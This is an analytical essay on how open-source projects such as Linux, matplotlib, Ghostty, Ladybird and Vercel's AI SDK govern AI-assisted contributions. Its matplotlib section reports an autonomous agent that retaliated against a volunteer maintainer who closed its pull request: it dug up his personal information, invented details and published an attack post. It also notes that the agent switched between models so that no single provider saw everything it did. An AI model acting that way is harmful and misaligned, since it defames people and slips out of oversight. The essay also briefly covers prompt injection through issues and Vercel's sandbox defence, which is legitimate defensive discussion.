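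When someone repairs a wifi driver, a maintainer for wireless code reviews the patch, perhaps asks for a better version, and applies it to a separate copy of the kernel. The wireless maintainers pass their collected changes to the networking maintainers, who pass theirs to Linus Torvalds, who started Linux in 1991 and still decides what goes into each release. Torvalds can't read the many thousands of changes in a release, so he relies on people he has worked with for years, and they rely on others in the same way. If a subsystem's maintainers send him poor work, he can refuse the whole batch.

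Every patch to the Linux kernel carries a line that begins "Signed-off-by" and gives the author's name and email address. The maintainer who applies the patch adds another. The kernel's developers adopted the line in 2004, after a company called SCO had claimed that Linux contained its code. Under the Developer Certificate of Origin, signers certify that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it under the kernel's licence. They don't certify that the code works or that they understand it, which hardly mattered when they had nearly always written it themselves.

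### The rule on AI help and the argument about the tag

*On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) described the kernel in August 2025 as still fairly sheltered from AI coding tools, though companies were pressing their developers to use them. Late that year Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, asked the annual maintainers' summit to settle on a position. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the summit agreed that a human must answer for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to document this but not to enforce it. The document came out with Linux 7.0 in April 2026.

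The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* states that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only humans can legally certify the origin of code. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, sign it, and take full responsibility for it. The review requirement is new, as the 2004 certificate did not mention reviewing. Nobody can check licence compliance thoroughly, because contributors have no practical way to tell whether a model has reproduced someone else's code. OpenSSL rewrote its contributor agreement to deal with the ownership of AI-written code, while the kernel left its certificate unchanged and placed the risk on the signer.

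The rule on naming the tool changed twice within months. At first, a patch had to carry an "Assisted-by" tag naming the agent and the model version. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons in *coding-assistants*. The tag would let developers find the code a model had touched if a court ruled against that model in a copyright case, or if the model proved prone to a certain kind of security flaw. He would not guess whether the tag would ever be useful for either purpose.

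In July Christian Brauner, another maintainer, proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" because he thought model names gave software companies free advertising and developers almost no information. Corbet was nervous about applying the patch without a clear consensus, and mentioned that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags before accepting patches. Jeff Layton wanted to drop the requirement, partly because so many people ignored it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, answered, "Then let's move to get people to follow it" (Stoakes 2026, in *Documentation*). The patch shortening the tag was accepted.

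By October Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind. Levin, who had written the original rule, now proposed to remove the tag. According to Levin's figures, reported in Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), about 10% of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh test version carried the tag, though developers believed that far more had involved AI. Some contributors had never heard of the rule and others left the tag out on purpose, so reviewers could not tell from a missing tag whether AI had been used.

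Laurent Pinchart objected that the kernel needed clear expectations about AI even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied that he rejected any rule against particular tools, and suggested sarcastically that developers should also give up compilers and write assembly code to prove they understood their programs. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a compiler translates a program that someone has written, whereas a person can get a patch from an agent without working out the fix. But Torvalds's test, whether developers understand what they are doing, doesn't depend on the comparison and applies equally to code copied from a colleague.

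Pinchart's point is also sound, because even an unenforceable expectation can guide the many contributors who mean well. The maintainers partly accepted this. They still wanted to know how a patch was made, but in the cover letter (the email that introduces a series of patches) rather than in the code's permanent history, according to an LWN report that LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes. By early November, the kernel's documentation no longer had a section on the tag.

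LPAR, a personal blog, opposed the change for two reasons. It argued that nobody will be able to tell easily whether AI introduced a serious defect. It also argued that, since US law gives no copyright to purely AI-generated work, a kernel whose AI-written parts nobody can identify may become impossible to protect under its licence, the GPL. The first objection is right in principle, but the tag was already failing to identify AI-written code if most AI-assisted patches lacked it. The cover letters will also stay in the mailing list's public archive, though someone would have to search for them by hand. The copyright objection is overstated, because thousands of people hold copyright in the code they wrote themselves, and any of them can enforce the licence on that code. The objection is stronger for new parts of the kernel that agents wrote almost entirely.

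### The flood on the security list

The kernel has a private mailing list for reports of security flaws, so that maintainers can fix them before attackers learn of them. In 2025 Kroah-Hartman counted about one AI-invented report a week and thought this "not bad overall" (*Quote of the week*, 2025). On 17 May 2026, Torvalds announced the fourth test version of Linux 7.1 and wrote that a continued flood of AI reports had made the list "almost entirely unmanageable". According to GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026), reporters were using AI to find problems that others had often already reported.

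He complained more about duplicate reports than about invented bugs. Different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools, and people on the list spent their time forwarding reports or replying that a bug had been fixed a week or a month earlier. He concluded, as quoted in *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4*, that bugs found by AI were "pretty much by definition not secret" and that handling them on a private list wasted everyone's time. He asked people who found bugs this way to write a patch as well, and to add something of their own to what the AI had done.

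curl's maintainers reached a similar view about minor flaws five months later, since attackers can use the same tools. "By definition" is too strong, though. Some finders use models that the public can't get, and a flaw that only those models can find is still worth keeping secret.

The kernel then wrote instructions for the agents themselves. Between late July and September, its developers added a procedure for finding and fixing bugs to the AI document. The Linux kernel documentation tells an AI assistant to:

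1. read the whole process documentation, and not just the parts that a keyword search turns up;
2. try to build a program that triggers the bug, and stop if the bug turns out not to be real;
3. write a fix, which is compulsory because an assistant able to find a bug can nearly always fix it;
4. build the kernel and check that the fix works;
5. state plainly anything it could not test;
6. decide with the help of the kernel's threat model, which sets out what counts as a security flaw, whether the bug is one;
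7. leave the result to the person, since the assistant must never send anything itself.

These steps move work from the maintainer to the finder, who has an agent to do it. A careless owner can still tell the agent to skip them. But coding agents usually read a project's instructions, so the steps may help with people who didn't know what maintainers needed. Levin's figures suggest there are many such people.

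By November there were signs of improvement. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reported that BPF, a part of the kernel that safely runs small programs inside it, had received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reported Torvalds's suggestion that the worst might be over. He said this while releasing an unusually large test version, so it was too early to call the improvement a trend.

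Fixes also need reviewers. On 11 November, Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reported that Lorenzo Stoakes, a leading reviewer of the kernel's memory management code, was stepping back because of AI slop. Stoakes said slop was "pretty much half of what I see, if not more" and expected it to get worse. The burden may therefore have moved from the security list to patch reviewers. Requiring a fix with every bug makes that more likely, because an unnecessary patch takes longer to judge than an unnecessary report.

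Kernel maintainers are responding to the shortage of reviewers with more AI. *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* (Gushchin and Brewer, 2026) describes a reviewing tool that a Google team built to help them catch bugs. When some developers objected to its comments in July, Torvalds wrote that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects" (Ferreira, 2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*). In August Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, announced a budget for reviewing patches with Meta's models. Reviewers run several leading models on each patch to weed out problems that a model has invented (Posch, 2026, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*). An agent may now write a patch that other models review, so the sign-offs matter more than before, because they may be the only point at which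 a person has to vouch for the patch.

### An agent's attack on a matplotlib maintainer

matplotlib's maintainers are mostly volunteers. Scott Shambaugh, one of them, described the incident in a series of blog posts that began with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). He had opened an issue that proposed replacing one function with a slightly faster equivalent. He had already measured the gain, and writing all this up took him longer than making the change would have. He left the work undone because matplotlib keeps some easy tasks for newcomers, who learn from them how to contribute.

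On 10 February an account under the name MJ Rathbun sent a pull request that made the change and reported a 36% gain in speed. Its website identified it as an agent running on OpenClaw, the open-source agent program. matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to take responsibility for any new code, and this task was meant for human beginners. Shambaugh closed the request with a short explanation.

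The agent then published a blog post naming him and linked to it from the closed pull request, adding, "Judge the code, not the coder." It had searched his past contributions, found speed improvements of his own that the project had merged, and used them to call him a hypocrite. It also accused him of prejudice and blamed the refusal on insecurity and fear of competition. It had searched the web for his personal information, and it invented some of the details in the post. Another maintainer, Tim Hoffmann, replied patiently and explained the burden on reviewers. The agent later posted an apology but kept sending pull requests to other projects.

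Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had read its post before his. Their best argument, which the agent had also made, was that a faster library benefits its users whoever wrote the change. After further discussion, the maintainers decided that this speed-up depended too much on the machine to be worth having. Even if it had been worthwhile, they would still have had to look after the new code. Judging only the code is also risky, because that is how xz's maintainer came to trust Jia Tan.

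About a week after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. The operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could help scientific software, and denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. The agent ran on a separate machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator left it running for six days after the post appeared and didn't explain why. The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down when it was right.

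Shambaugh thought it most likely that the agent had written the attack without being told to. The account had been active for 59 hours without a break, and the post appeared about eight hours in. The unbroken activity shows that software was running the account, but a person could still have sent it a message during that time. This uncertainty matters less because the operator chose the agent's instructions, gave it a place to publish and did not supervise it. In either case, matplotlib's maintainers had nobody to complain to.

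The news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Within days its editor withdrew the article and apologised publicly. It mattered that the publisher was identifiable, because readers knew whom to blame and someone there had a reputation to lose.

matplotlib's rule worked, in the narrow sense that no unwanted code got in. What it couldn't do was make refusal safe. Shambaugh held out, unlike the Anaconda maintainer in the Fedora case, but someone with less confidence, or with something embarrassing online, might not have.

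### What other projects ask of contributors

Most projects have no written position on contributors' use of AI. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects that were still active in 2026 and had at least 100 commits. They searched the contribution guidelines and standard policy files for AI-related terms, read the matches, and found rules for contributors in 118 projects.

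| What the 118 policies provide | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome AI help | 60 | 51% |
| Permit it without encouragement | 32 | 27% |
| Discourage or forbid it | 26 | 22% |
| Ask contributors to disclose it | 60 | 51% |
| Require a human in the loop | 88 | 74% |

At the strict end, the image editor Aseprite refuses to merge code that an AI wrote or co-wrote. Immich, a photo library, says it bans such code because it needs a lot of back-and-forth. Mastodon, the social network, discourages AI help to protect "genuine human interaction". At the other end, the database ClickHouse treats AI as an ordinary tool, like a keyboard, and doesn't ask contributors to mention it. OpenClaw calls AI pull requests "first-class citizens" and asks only that contributors be open about using AI. The Python tool uv also welcomes AI help, but it requires a human who understands the work and excludes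 autonomous agents.

The figure for disclosure overstates how many projects require it. Hora and Robbes count Electron, a toolkit for desktop programs, though its policy only encourages disclosure. Several other policies ask for disclosure when AI did a "significant" or "meaningful" part of the work, without defining the word. The sample also consists of famous projects. The median project with a policy had 373 contributors, so the study doesn't show what a library with one maintainer does.

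More policies require a responsible human than require disclosure, and the kernel ended up with the same priority. That seems right, because a contributor can easily hide the use of an agent but can't easily hide being unable to answer a reviewer's questions about a change.

Reviewers can mistake a person for an AI agent. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) reports a discussion among fifteen maintainers at EuroPython, a large Python conference, where one described pressing a contributor who seemed to be an agent but turned out to be a person. The session's hosts had expected to hear mostly about reviewing time, but the group kept returning to the loss of contact with people. Teaching newcomers was part of what kept many of them working, and an agent's owner may never read a maintainer's reply. Fifteen people at one session can't represent maintainers in general.

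Maintainers were also troubled by questions of credit. One redid bots' small fixes by hand to avoid crediting an agent. Others encountered contributors who sent many pull requests to well-known projects to improve their profiles for employers. Wasser had recently banned an apparent agent that sent one project dozens of pull requests within hours, along with frivolous comments presented as reviews.

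### A manifest that agents can read

Policies like these are written for people. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file, the Agent Governance Manifest, that both people and agents can follow. Its audit covered 50 GitHub projects, including 23,237 pull requests and 19,884 issues. Many of the projects had instructions for agents on how to build and test the code, but none had project-wide rules linking the risk of a change to the evidence it needed and to the person who confirmed it.

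The manifest divides a project into risk zones and sets the evidence required for each. Suppose a contributor's agent edits login code. The agent reads the manifest, finds that the file is in a high-risk zone, and gathers the required evidence, perhaps a regression test and a description of the change. The contributor confirms the evidence. A report lists anything missing, and a gate blocks the change until it is supplied. A maintainer then decides whether to merge. Under the rules Baltes and colleagues propose, contributors would provide much the same evidence, but the manifest puts the rules in a form that tools can check.

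In the controlled test, 15 participants acted as reviewers in 75 tasks. They identified the exact risk class in 37 of the 38 tasks where they had the manifest's materials, and in 15 of the 37 where they did not. They rated the support 6.14 on a seven-point scale with the materials and 3.27 without them. Another 15 people used agents to prepare contributions in 45 tasks. Every package represented the central facts correctly, and 41 passed a strict format check.

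The gap between 97% and 41% mostly shows that people apply a project's rules better when someone has organised them. The headline results don't show that reviewers caught more bad changes or spent less time, which matters most to a maintainer with a long queue. The value of the contributor's confirmation also depends on how carefully they read what they are confirming. The manifest would still be useful for sorting, because a tool can send back an incomplete package before anyone spends time on it.

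### What it takes for someone to answer for a change

A project can hold someone accountable for a change if it can identify them and refuse or sanction them, and if they understand the code and will repair it when it breaks. Each of the rules above covers part of this.

| Rule | What it secures | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off by a person | A name on each change | A false name, or a signature on unread code |
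| Disclosure of AI use | A warning to the reviewer | Silence |
| Contributors must explain their code | Understanding on the day of the review | Explanations that an agent wrote |
| Bans and blocks | Refusal | A new account |
| Manifest with evidence gates | Tests and a risk class before review | Confirmation without reading |
| Named maintainers for each subsystem | Later repair | Maintainers who leave |

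The kernel's sign-off needs only a name and an address that people know, so a persona like Jia Tan could have signed patches for years. Meeting contributors in person, as Debian does, would prevent this, but no project could do it for everyone who sends a small fix. It makes more sense for projects to check identity before giving someone authority, and to rely on review until then.

It is harder to test whether contributors understand their code now that an agent can write the explanation. Baltes and colleagues would reserve line-by-line walkthroughs mainly for newcomers and doubtful cases, but a walkthrough is probably also worth a reviewer's time wherever a mistake would be serious.

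Sanctions work better in the kernel than on GitHub because patches pass through a chain of maintainers. A wireless maintainer who passes on bad patches risks losing the trust of the networking maintainers, so they have a reason to turn careless senders away. The anonymous operator of the MJ Rathbun account had no standing to lose, so neither this pressure nor Ostrom's graduated sanctions would have worked. This doesn't settle whether the law could reach such an operator.

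Maintainers are responsible for later repairs, whoever wrote the code. A maintainer with a good agent can now fix many small bugs in a stranger's code in minutes, but someone still has to decide whether each fix is right. In the kernel's memory management, one of the people who made those decisions has just stepped back.

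## Projects that stopped taking outside code: Ghostty, tldraw, Ladybird and Codex

The kernel and matplotlib still accept code from strangers who follow their rules. During 2026, several well-known projects, including Ghostty, tldraw, Ladybird and Codex, stopped accepting such code or restricted it. The people who run these four projects all work with coding agents, which is a large part of why they need outside code less.

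Few projects have stopped taking outside code. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) extended an earlier survey of 118 policies to 281, most of them from the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub. Of these, 83% permit or encourage AI help with code. Only three policies ended outside pull requests, nine restricted new or outside contributors, and six required approval before anyone sent a pull request. The counts cover written policies, so they miss projects that only changed a setting on GitHub.

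### Four gates and the reasons for them

Ghostty is a terminal emulator, the window where programmers type commands. In August 2025 its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, began requiring contributors to disclose any use of AI. According to the analyst firm RedMonk, in late January 2026 he began accepting AI-generated changes only from maintainers or for issues the project had already approved. Anyone who submitted bad AI-generated changes faced a permanent ban. Hashimoto called this "an anti-idiot stance" rather than an anti-AI one, since many of Ghostty's maintainers use AI daily. He also offered to keep helping junior developers who put the AI aside and made an effort.

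Ghostty then began vetting new contributors before reviewing their code. A first-time contributor opens a "Vouch Request" and briefly explains, without using AI, what they want to change and why. If a maintainer approves, the person may send pull requests from then on. The project automatically closes pull requests from anyone else. A banned sender who opens a new account has to ask for a vouch again, which fixes the weakness that made curl's bans useless. Ghostty also publishes a list of people it has denounced for bad AI contributions, which other projects may use. Maintainers sometimes mistake a person for an agent, so a mistaken entry could lead other projects to reject that person too.

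tldraw is a toolkit for adding drawing canvases to web pages. In January 2026 its founder, Steve Ruiz, announced that the project would automatically close all outside pull requests. *Stay away from my trash!* (Ruiz, 2026) describes requests that looked good and passed the tests. Their senders ignored the project's template, abandoned large changes because they had not signed the contributor agreement, and had sent dozens of other requests to dozens of projects.

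Some of the strangest requests began with Ruiz's own tools. When he noticed a small fault, he typed a few words into a Claude Code command that expanded them into a full bug report, sometimes about a bug that did not exist. Outsiders passed these reports to their agents, which wrote fixes for the imaginary bugs. Someone who didn't know the project as Ruiz did could not tell that such a report made no sense. tldraw therefore caused some of these requests itself, and labeling the machine-written drafts might have reduced them.

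Ruiz also made a wider argument that doesn't depend on that episode. He asked why he would want somebody else to write the code if writing it is the easy part, and said the value of outside code was "probably less than zero". He recalled his own early contribution to Excalidraw, another drawing tool, whose maintainers closed his first request and asked him to discuss the problem. The design took several rounds to settle, and with today's tools, writing the final code would have been almost a formality. According to RedMonk, he said the closure to outside code would last until GitHub gave maintainers better controls.

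Andreas Kling leads Ladybird, a new web browser. On 5 June 2026 the project stopped taking public pull requests, closed all the open ones, and refused to consider patches sent by email or through forks. In *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* (2026), Kling argued that a substantial patch used to show effort, and therefore good faith, but no longer does. Browsers run code from every website their users visit, so an attacker needs only one well-disguised flaw. Kling also wanted the people who introduce a change to answer for it. Outsiders may still report bugs, test websites and discuss designs.

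Kling had already shown how much one maintainer can do with agents. According to Slashdot's *Ladybird Browser Stops Accepting Public Pull Requests*, Kling used Claude Code and Codex to translate Ladybird's JavaScript engine into Rust. The translation came to about 25,000 lines and took about two weeks and hundreds of small prompts. Kling required the old and new versions to produce identical output, so a machine could check the result, which made the translation easier to verify than most changes to a browser.

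Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and the program that developers run on their own computers is open source. Under rules adopted on 26 January 2026, OpenAI might invite an outsider to submit a change if the problem was well understood, the approach matched the team's own and the issue was a high priority. It closed all other requests unread. By early September it had stopped inviting changes too. In its *Contributing* guide, OpenAI explains that outsiders can't see its plans, that they often work on minor issues, and that reviewing their changes can take longer than making the fix directly. It also says that writing the code is fairly simple with Codex's help, a claim that promotes its own product. Unlike volunteers, OpenAI can find new maintainers by hiring them.

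Some projects restrict outside code without refusing all of it. The maintainers of Godot, a free game engine, announced in *Contribution policy 2026* (2026) that people with three or fewer merged pull requests would need permission before sending new features or large restructurings. Newcomers can still send bug fixes, which let them learn the code and let the maintainers get to know them.

### GitHub's controls and what they have achieved

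tldraw planned to close unwanted requests automatically after they arrived. On 13 February 2026 GitHub gave maintainers a way to prevent them. As GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) explains, a project can now turn pull requests off completely, which also hides the old ones, or let only people with write access open them. The company was uneasy about this. In GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, Ashley Wolf, who directs its open-source programmes, warned that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors who act in good faith.

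On 17 June, GitHub added a less drastic control that lets maintainers cap how many pull requests a person without write access can have open at once. Maintainers can exempt people they trust (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Pull requests that an agent opens count towards its user's limit, but drafts don't. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026) reported a developer's objection that people could get around the cap by submitting drafts.

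By the end of June GitHub had extended its controls to issues, a sensible precaution because a project that refuses code still receives bug reports, and no automated test can reject a false one. *You can contribute if* (Robles and German, 2026), a study of 209 projects' policies, found that NumPy, SciPy, matplotlib and several others accept disclosed AI-written code but prohibit AI-written issue descriptions for that reason. curl had the same problem with its security reports. Closing pull requests may therefore move some of the slop into bug reports, where it is harder to filter.

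On 6 August GitHub let organisations set one limit on open pull requests per user for all their projects (GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026)). The limit can be from 1 to 1,000, and the automatic exemption for people with enough merged pull requests came in October. Edouard Choinière, who works on the mapping software GRASS, set the limit at 20 to avoid bothering regular contributors. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user* (2026), a message to the project's steering committee, Choinière also explained that nobody was on the exempt list so that the limit would still apply if someone hijacked a regular contributor's account.

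Nobody has published measurements of these controls' effects. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, written in the month the limit appeared, relies on three quotations from maintainers. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, said the limit had made the team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a package manager, valued it as a defence against enthusiasts who sent many near-identical changes. Both accounts are believable, but GitHub chose them and published no figures on waiting times, hours of review or what happened to newcomers' requests.

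A cap may have only a modest effect, because it limits each sender but not the number of senders. The people whose requests maintainers had flagged as slop sent, on average, fewer than two of them each over two years. A cap of three would have stopped few of those requests, though it would have limited the occasional person who sent dozens. GitHub admits that a cap in one project does nothing about someone who sends requests to hundreds of projects, as the senders Ruiz complained of did.

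### When a stranger's code costs more than an agent's

*Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) gives a common economic explanation for the closures. A maintainer who understands a problem and knows the project can now direct an agent to write the change. Reviewing a stranger's version still means working out what it is for, checking that it is right and fits the rest of the code, and accepting responsibility for it afterwards. Once directing an agent takes less time than reviewing, outside code no longer saves maintainers work, even if it is good and a person wrote every line. This explains why Ladybird and Codex refuse all outside code, not just AI-written code.

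Review used to bring projects more than labour, however. In their study of policies, Robles and German name three benefits of the time a maintainer spends reviewing: a useful change, protection of the project's design and direction, and sometimes a new long-term contributor. Code from the maintainer's own agent can provide the useful change and, with care, protect the design and direction, but it can't provide a new contributor.

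As an invented example, suppose a review takes 40 minutes and one submission in ten is usable. Each merged change then takes 400 minutes of review. If a maintainer can direct and check an agent in 60 minutes, each merged outside change takes 340 minutes more than doing the work in-house. Leaving aside any value from recruitment, accepting outside code takes no more time than in-house work only if at least two submissions in three are usable. At the 85% merge rate in the 2014 study, each merged change would take about 47 minutes of review.

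Accepting outside code can still save time overall if some contributors become maintainers. If one merged change in 200 eventually brings the project a maintainer, finding that person takes 200 × 340 = 68,000 extra minutes, or about 1,130 hours. A recruit who saves the others five hours a week makes up that time in a little over four years. The result depends heavily on how fast the maintainer can reject the nine bad submissions for each good one. If each rejection takes 5 minutes and only the good submission gets the full 40, a merged change takes 85 minutes, and the extra time falls from 340 minutes to 25.

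| Merged outside changes per new maintainer | Hours a recruit must save if every submission takes 40 minutes | The same if bad ones take 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 283 | 21 |
| 200 | 1,133 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 5,667 | 417 |

Quick rejection therefore matters more than almost anything else in the example. tldraw's pull requests looked correct and passed their tests, so the project is nearer the middle column. A vouch request is meant to reach the right-hand column by having the maintainer read a few sentences before any code. Godot's rule similarly limits newcomers to changes that are quicker to judge.

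The 60-minute figure for the maintainer's own agent is the least certain. Robles and German accept maintainers' reports that this takes little effort, and no study has timed both jobs in the same project. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, so checking one's own agent's work properly takes real work too. SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source* reports that on most mornings Hashimoto sends new GitHub issues to an agent for a first pass, with a hit rate of about 10 to 20%.

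Maintainers may also undervalue recruits. A maintainer spends hours reviewing a recruit's work now, but a successor is most valuable after the maintainer has left, when the benefit goes to users. Maintainers who consider only their own workload will therefore recruit too few people, for much the same reason that companies pay too little for upkeep.

### Who comes after the present maintainers

Robles and German call the new arrangement a stewardship community, in which a small core decides what goes into the software and writes it, usually with agents, while a wider group contributes bug reports, requirements and discussion. They compare the core to a land trust, which looks after land for a community that uses it and helps care for it but doesn't control it. Their examples include Ghostty, Ladybird and Codex, as well as two smaller projects, Swamp and Symfony Language Tools, whose maintainers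 write the code with agents and invite outsiders to report problems rather than send code.

In Ostrom's terms, closing a project to outside code gives it the clear boundary that open contribution lacked, but not collective choice, because outside users have no vote. The comparison with a land trust overstates the maintainers' obligations. Trustees have a legal duty to carry out the trust's purpose, while maintainers of a gated project can ignore every report they receive. Users whose needs the maintainers don't share can also no longer make their case by offering finished code. They can still fork the project, and agents should make a private fork easier to keep up to date, but this doesn't bring the project a new maintainer.

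Robles and German observe that land trusts treat training future stewards as part of their job, while gated projects risk assuming that successors will appear on their own. Kling acknowledges that many of Ladybird's developers started in open source by sending patches to projects they cared about, but he does not explain in the announcement how an outsider might now join them. Ghostty's approved contributors can at least earn more responsibility.

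*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) identifies five roles of the pull request, including letting project owners judge newcomers by their visible work before giving them the right to change code. It finds that most responses to AI take over or restrict one role and leave the rest to the pull request. Turning pull requests off removes all five roles for outsiders, so maintainers need another way to judge people. They could look for good bug analyses or design discussions, as Ruiz's Excalidraw story suggests, but an agent can write those too.

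The programming language Zig made the opposite choice from Ladybird by banning AI-written contributions and still accepting outside code from people. Loris Cro, who runs community affairs at the Zig Software Foundation, calls the reasoning "contributor poker" in Cro (2026), *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*. In the passage that Mill (2026) quotes, Cro explains that most of a contributor's value comes from later contributions, so reviewing a first pull request is a bet on the person who sent it. Willison (2026) quotes Cro as saying that Zig therefore helps newcomers finish imperfect changes, even though it already receives more requests than it can process. In the example above, Zig is betting that it will find a good recruit for every few changes it merges. The ban is meant to keep the chance of finding one high, but it relies on newcomers to be honest about their tools.

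Andrew Lamb argues for favouring people the project already knows. Lamb helps maintain DataFusion, a program for querying large datasets, and two related Apache projects. *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026) describes contributors who opened ten or more pull requests in a day, and who answered review comments within minutes with what seemed to be unedited AI text. The number of pull requests led DataFusion to introduce a cap. Lamb used to put newcomers first, as an investment in the community, but found that this left established contributors waiting weeks for a review. Lamb now gives priority to people who use the software, past contributors, changes that others have approved, and accounts more than a year old with some history.

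The delay to regular contributors is the best argument for gates, because it means gates could help succession rather than harm it. The next maintainer is more likely to be someone who has already sent ten good changes than someone sending a first one, and the regular may leave if nobody answers. A gate that gives reviewers more time for regulars could help keep them, at least until the project runs short of regulars. Lamb admits that newcomers who need a track record to get a review face a chicken-and-egg problem, and trusts that "motivated contributors will find a way". Some will, but Lamb gives no evidence on how many.

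Shutting out strangers probably saves maintainers more time on some projects than on others. It would have helped the maintainers in Afroz and colleagues' study very little, since nearly all their extra pull requests in 2025 came from regular contributors. Lamb's account is about different projects and dates from late 2026, when agents were better and far more common.

People tend to form ties with others like themselves, a pattern sociologists call homophily. Robles and German fear that approval by existing members will therefore narrow the group of contributors, and later the group of maintainers drawn from it. Ghostty's request for a short message in the writer's own voice could favour fluent English speakers, and a rule against AI help removes a tool that others might use to write one. Lamb's preference for established accounts favours those who got in earlier. These effects are plausible,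 but nobody has compared the people Ghostty approved with those it turned away. Open contribution was also selective, since it favoured people with free time.

Godot's rule and Ghostty's vouching look better than full closure for a volunteer project, because they save much of the reviewing time and still give strangers a way to join. Closure is easier to defend at Codex, where a company pays the maintainers and a disguised flaw could do as much harm as one in a browser. But there is no long-run evidence yet for either the gates or the fear about succession. Hora and colleagues call it unclear whether projects can keep such restrictions up without harming themselves, and Robles and German expect the consequences to take years to show. The oldest of the four gates is less than a year old, and even Jia Tan, who was working hard to become co-maintainer of xz, needed more than a year to get there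 from a first patch.

*A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) followed 37 popular projects from 2021 to 2025 and found that maintainers merged a falling share of newcomers' pull requests, even though the newcomers' descriptions grew 57% longer. This decline began before projects started restricting outside code, so before-and-after comparisons of those projects will have to allow for it. The share of newcomers who started with tasks marked for beginners stayed at about 27%, although projects marked fewer such tasks.

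## Maintainers who run agents: Vercel's AI SDK, SwiftTerm and an old WordPress plugin

Projects that refuse outside code rely on their maintainers' own agents to do the work instead. The best evidence that agents can do it comes from maintainers' accounts of their own projects. Three detailed accounts appeared between August and November 2026, covering projects of very different sizes. A company team maintains Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building programs that use AI models. Miguel de Icaza, a co-founder of the GNOME desktop, maintains SwiftTerm, a library for embedding a terminal window in another program. Ben Balter and another volunteer maintain WP Document Revisions, which adds document management to WordPress sites.

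### Vercel's software factory

The AI SDK has more than 20 million npm downloads a week and must keep up with constant changes in AI companies' services and in web frameworks. Grammel and Dodds (2026) report in *Building a software factory for AI SDK* that the project received more than 100 new issues a month, and that pull requests jumped after Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model. By late June 2026 the project had 1,022 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. Vercel, a web hosting company, responded with what it calls a software factory, a set of agents that each do one maintenance task. Its engineers considered using a single agent for everything but decided that separate ones would be easier to test and repair.

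On 24 July a user asked for a way to exclude chosen websites when an AI model searches the web. The request then went through these steps:

1. A classifying agent labelled the request a new feature and posted its reasons.
2. An analysis agent wrote a small program that tried to use the option, which failed because the option did not exist. The agent then specified how to add it without breaking existing programs.
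3. Another agent wrote the code, ran a real search with Wikipedia blocked, confirmed that the site was out of reach, and opened a pull request.
4. A review agent rated the risk of side effects and incompatibility as low, and approved the change.
5. Lars Grammel, a Vercel engineer, read the agents' evidence and the code, and merged it.
6. The factory prepared backports, which are copies of the change for older versions still in use. One conflicted with the older code, and an agent pushed a repair 17 minutes later. Grammel merged both.

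When a bug report comes in, one agent tries to reproduce the fault before another writes a fix. This is probably the step most worth copying, since curl's security team spent hours on reports of invented flaws and tldraw received fixes for bugs that did not exist. Failing to reproduce a fault doesn't prove the report false, but it gives the maintainers a good reason to read that report last.

Anyone can write an issue on a public project, so an attacker could hide instructions for the agents in one. Vercel runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that holds only the passwords and keys the task needs, and restricts its network access. A team member must approve every merge.

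In the first four weeks, the factory wrote 25 to 35% of the pull requests the team merged each week. For version 6, an older release, the share was more than half, mostly because the team had often skipped backports when they caused conflicts. Open issues fell from 1,022 to 844 by early August, and open bugs fell by about a quarter. At that rate, the remaining backlog would take a little over six months to clear.

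Vercel's claim that the factory "closes 70-80% of issues" could be misread as a share of all issues. The detailed results show that it closed over 75% of the issues closed in July, and most of the backlog was still open. Vercel does not say how many of the closed issues were fixed and how many were closed for other reasons, such as being duplicates or out of date.

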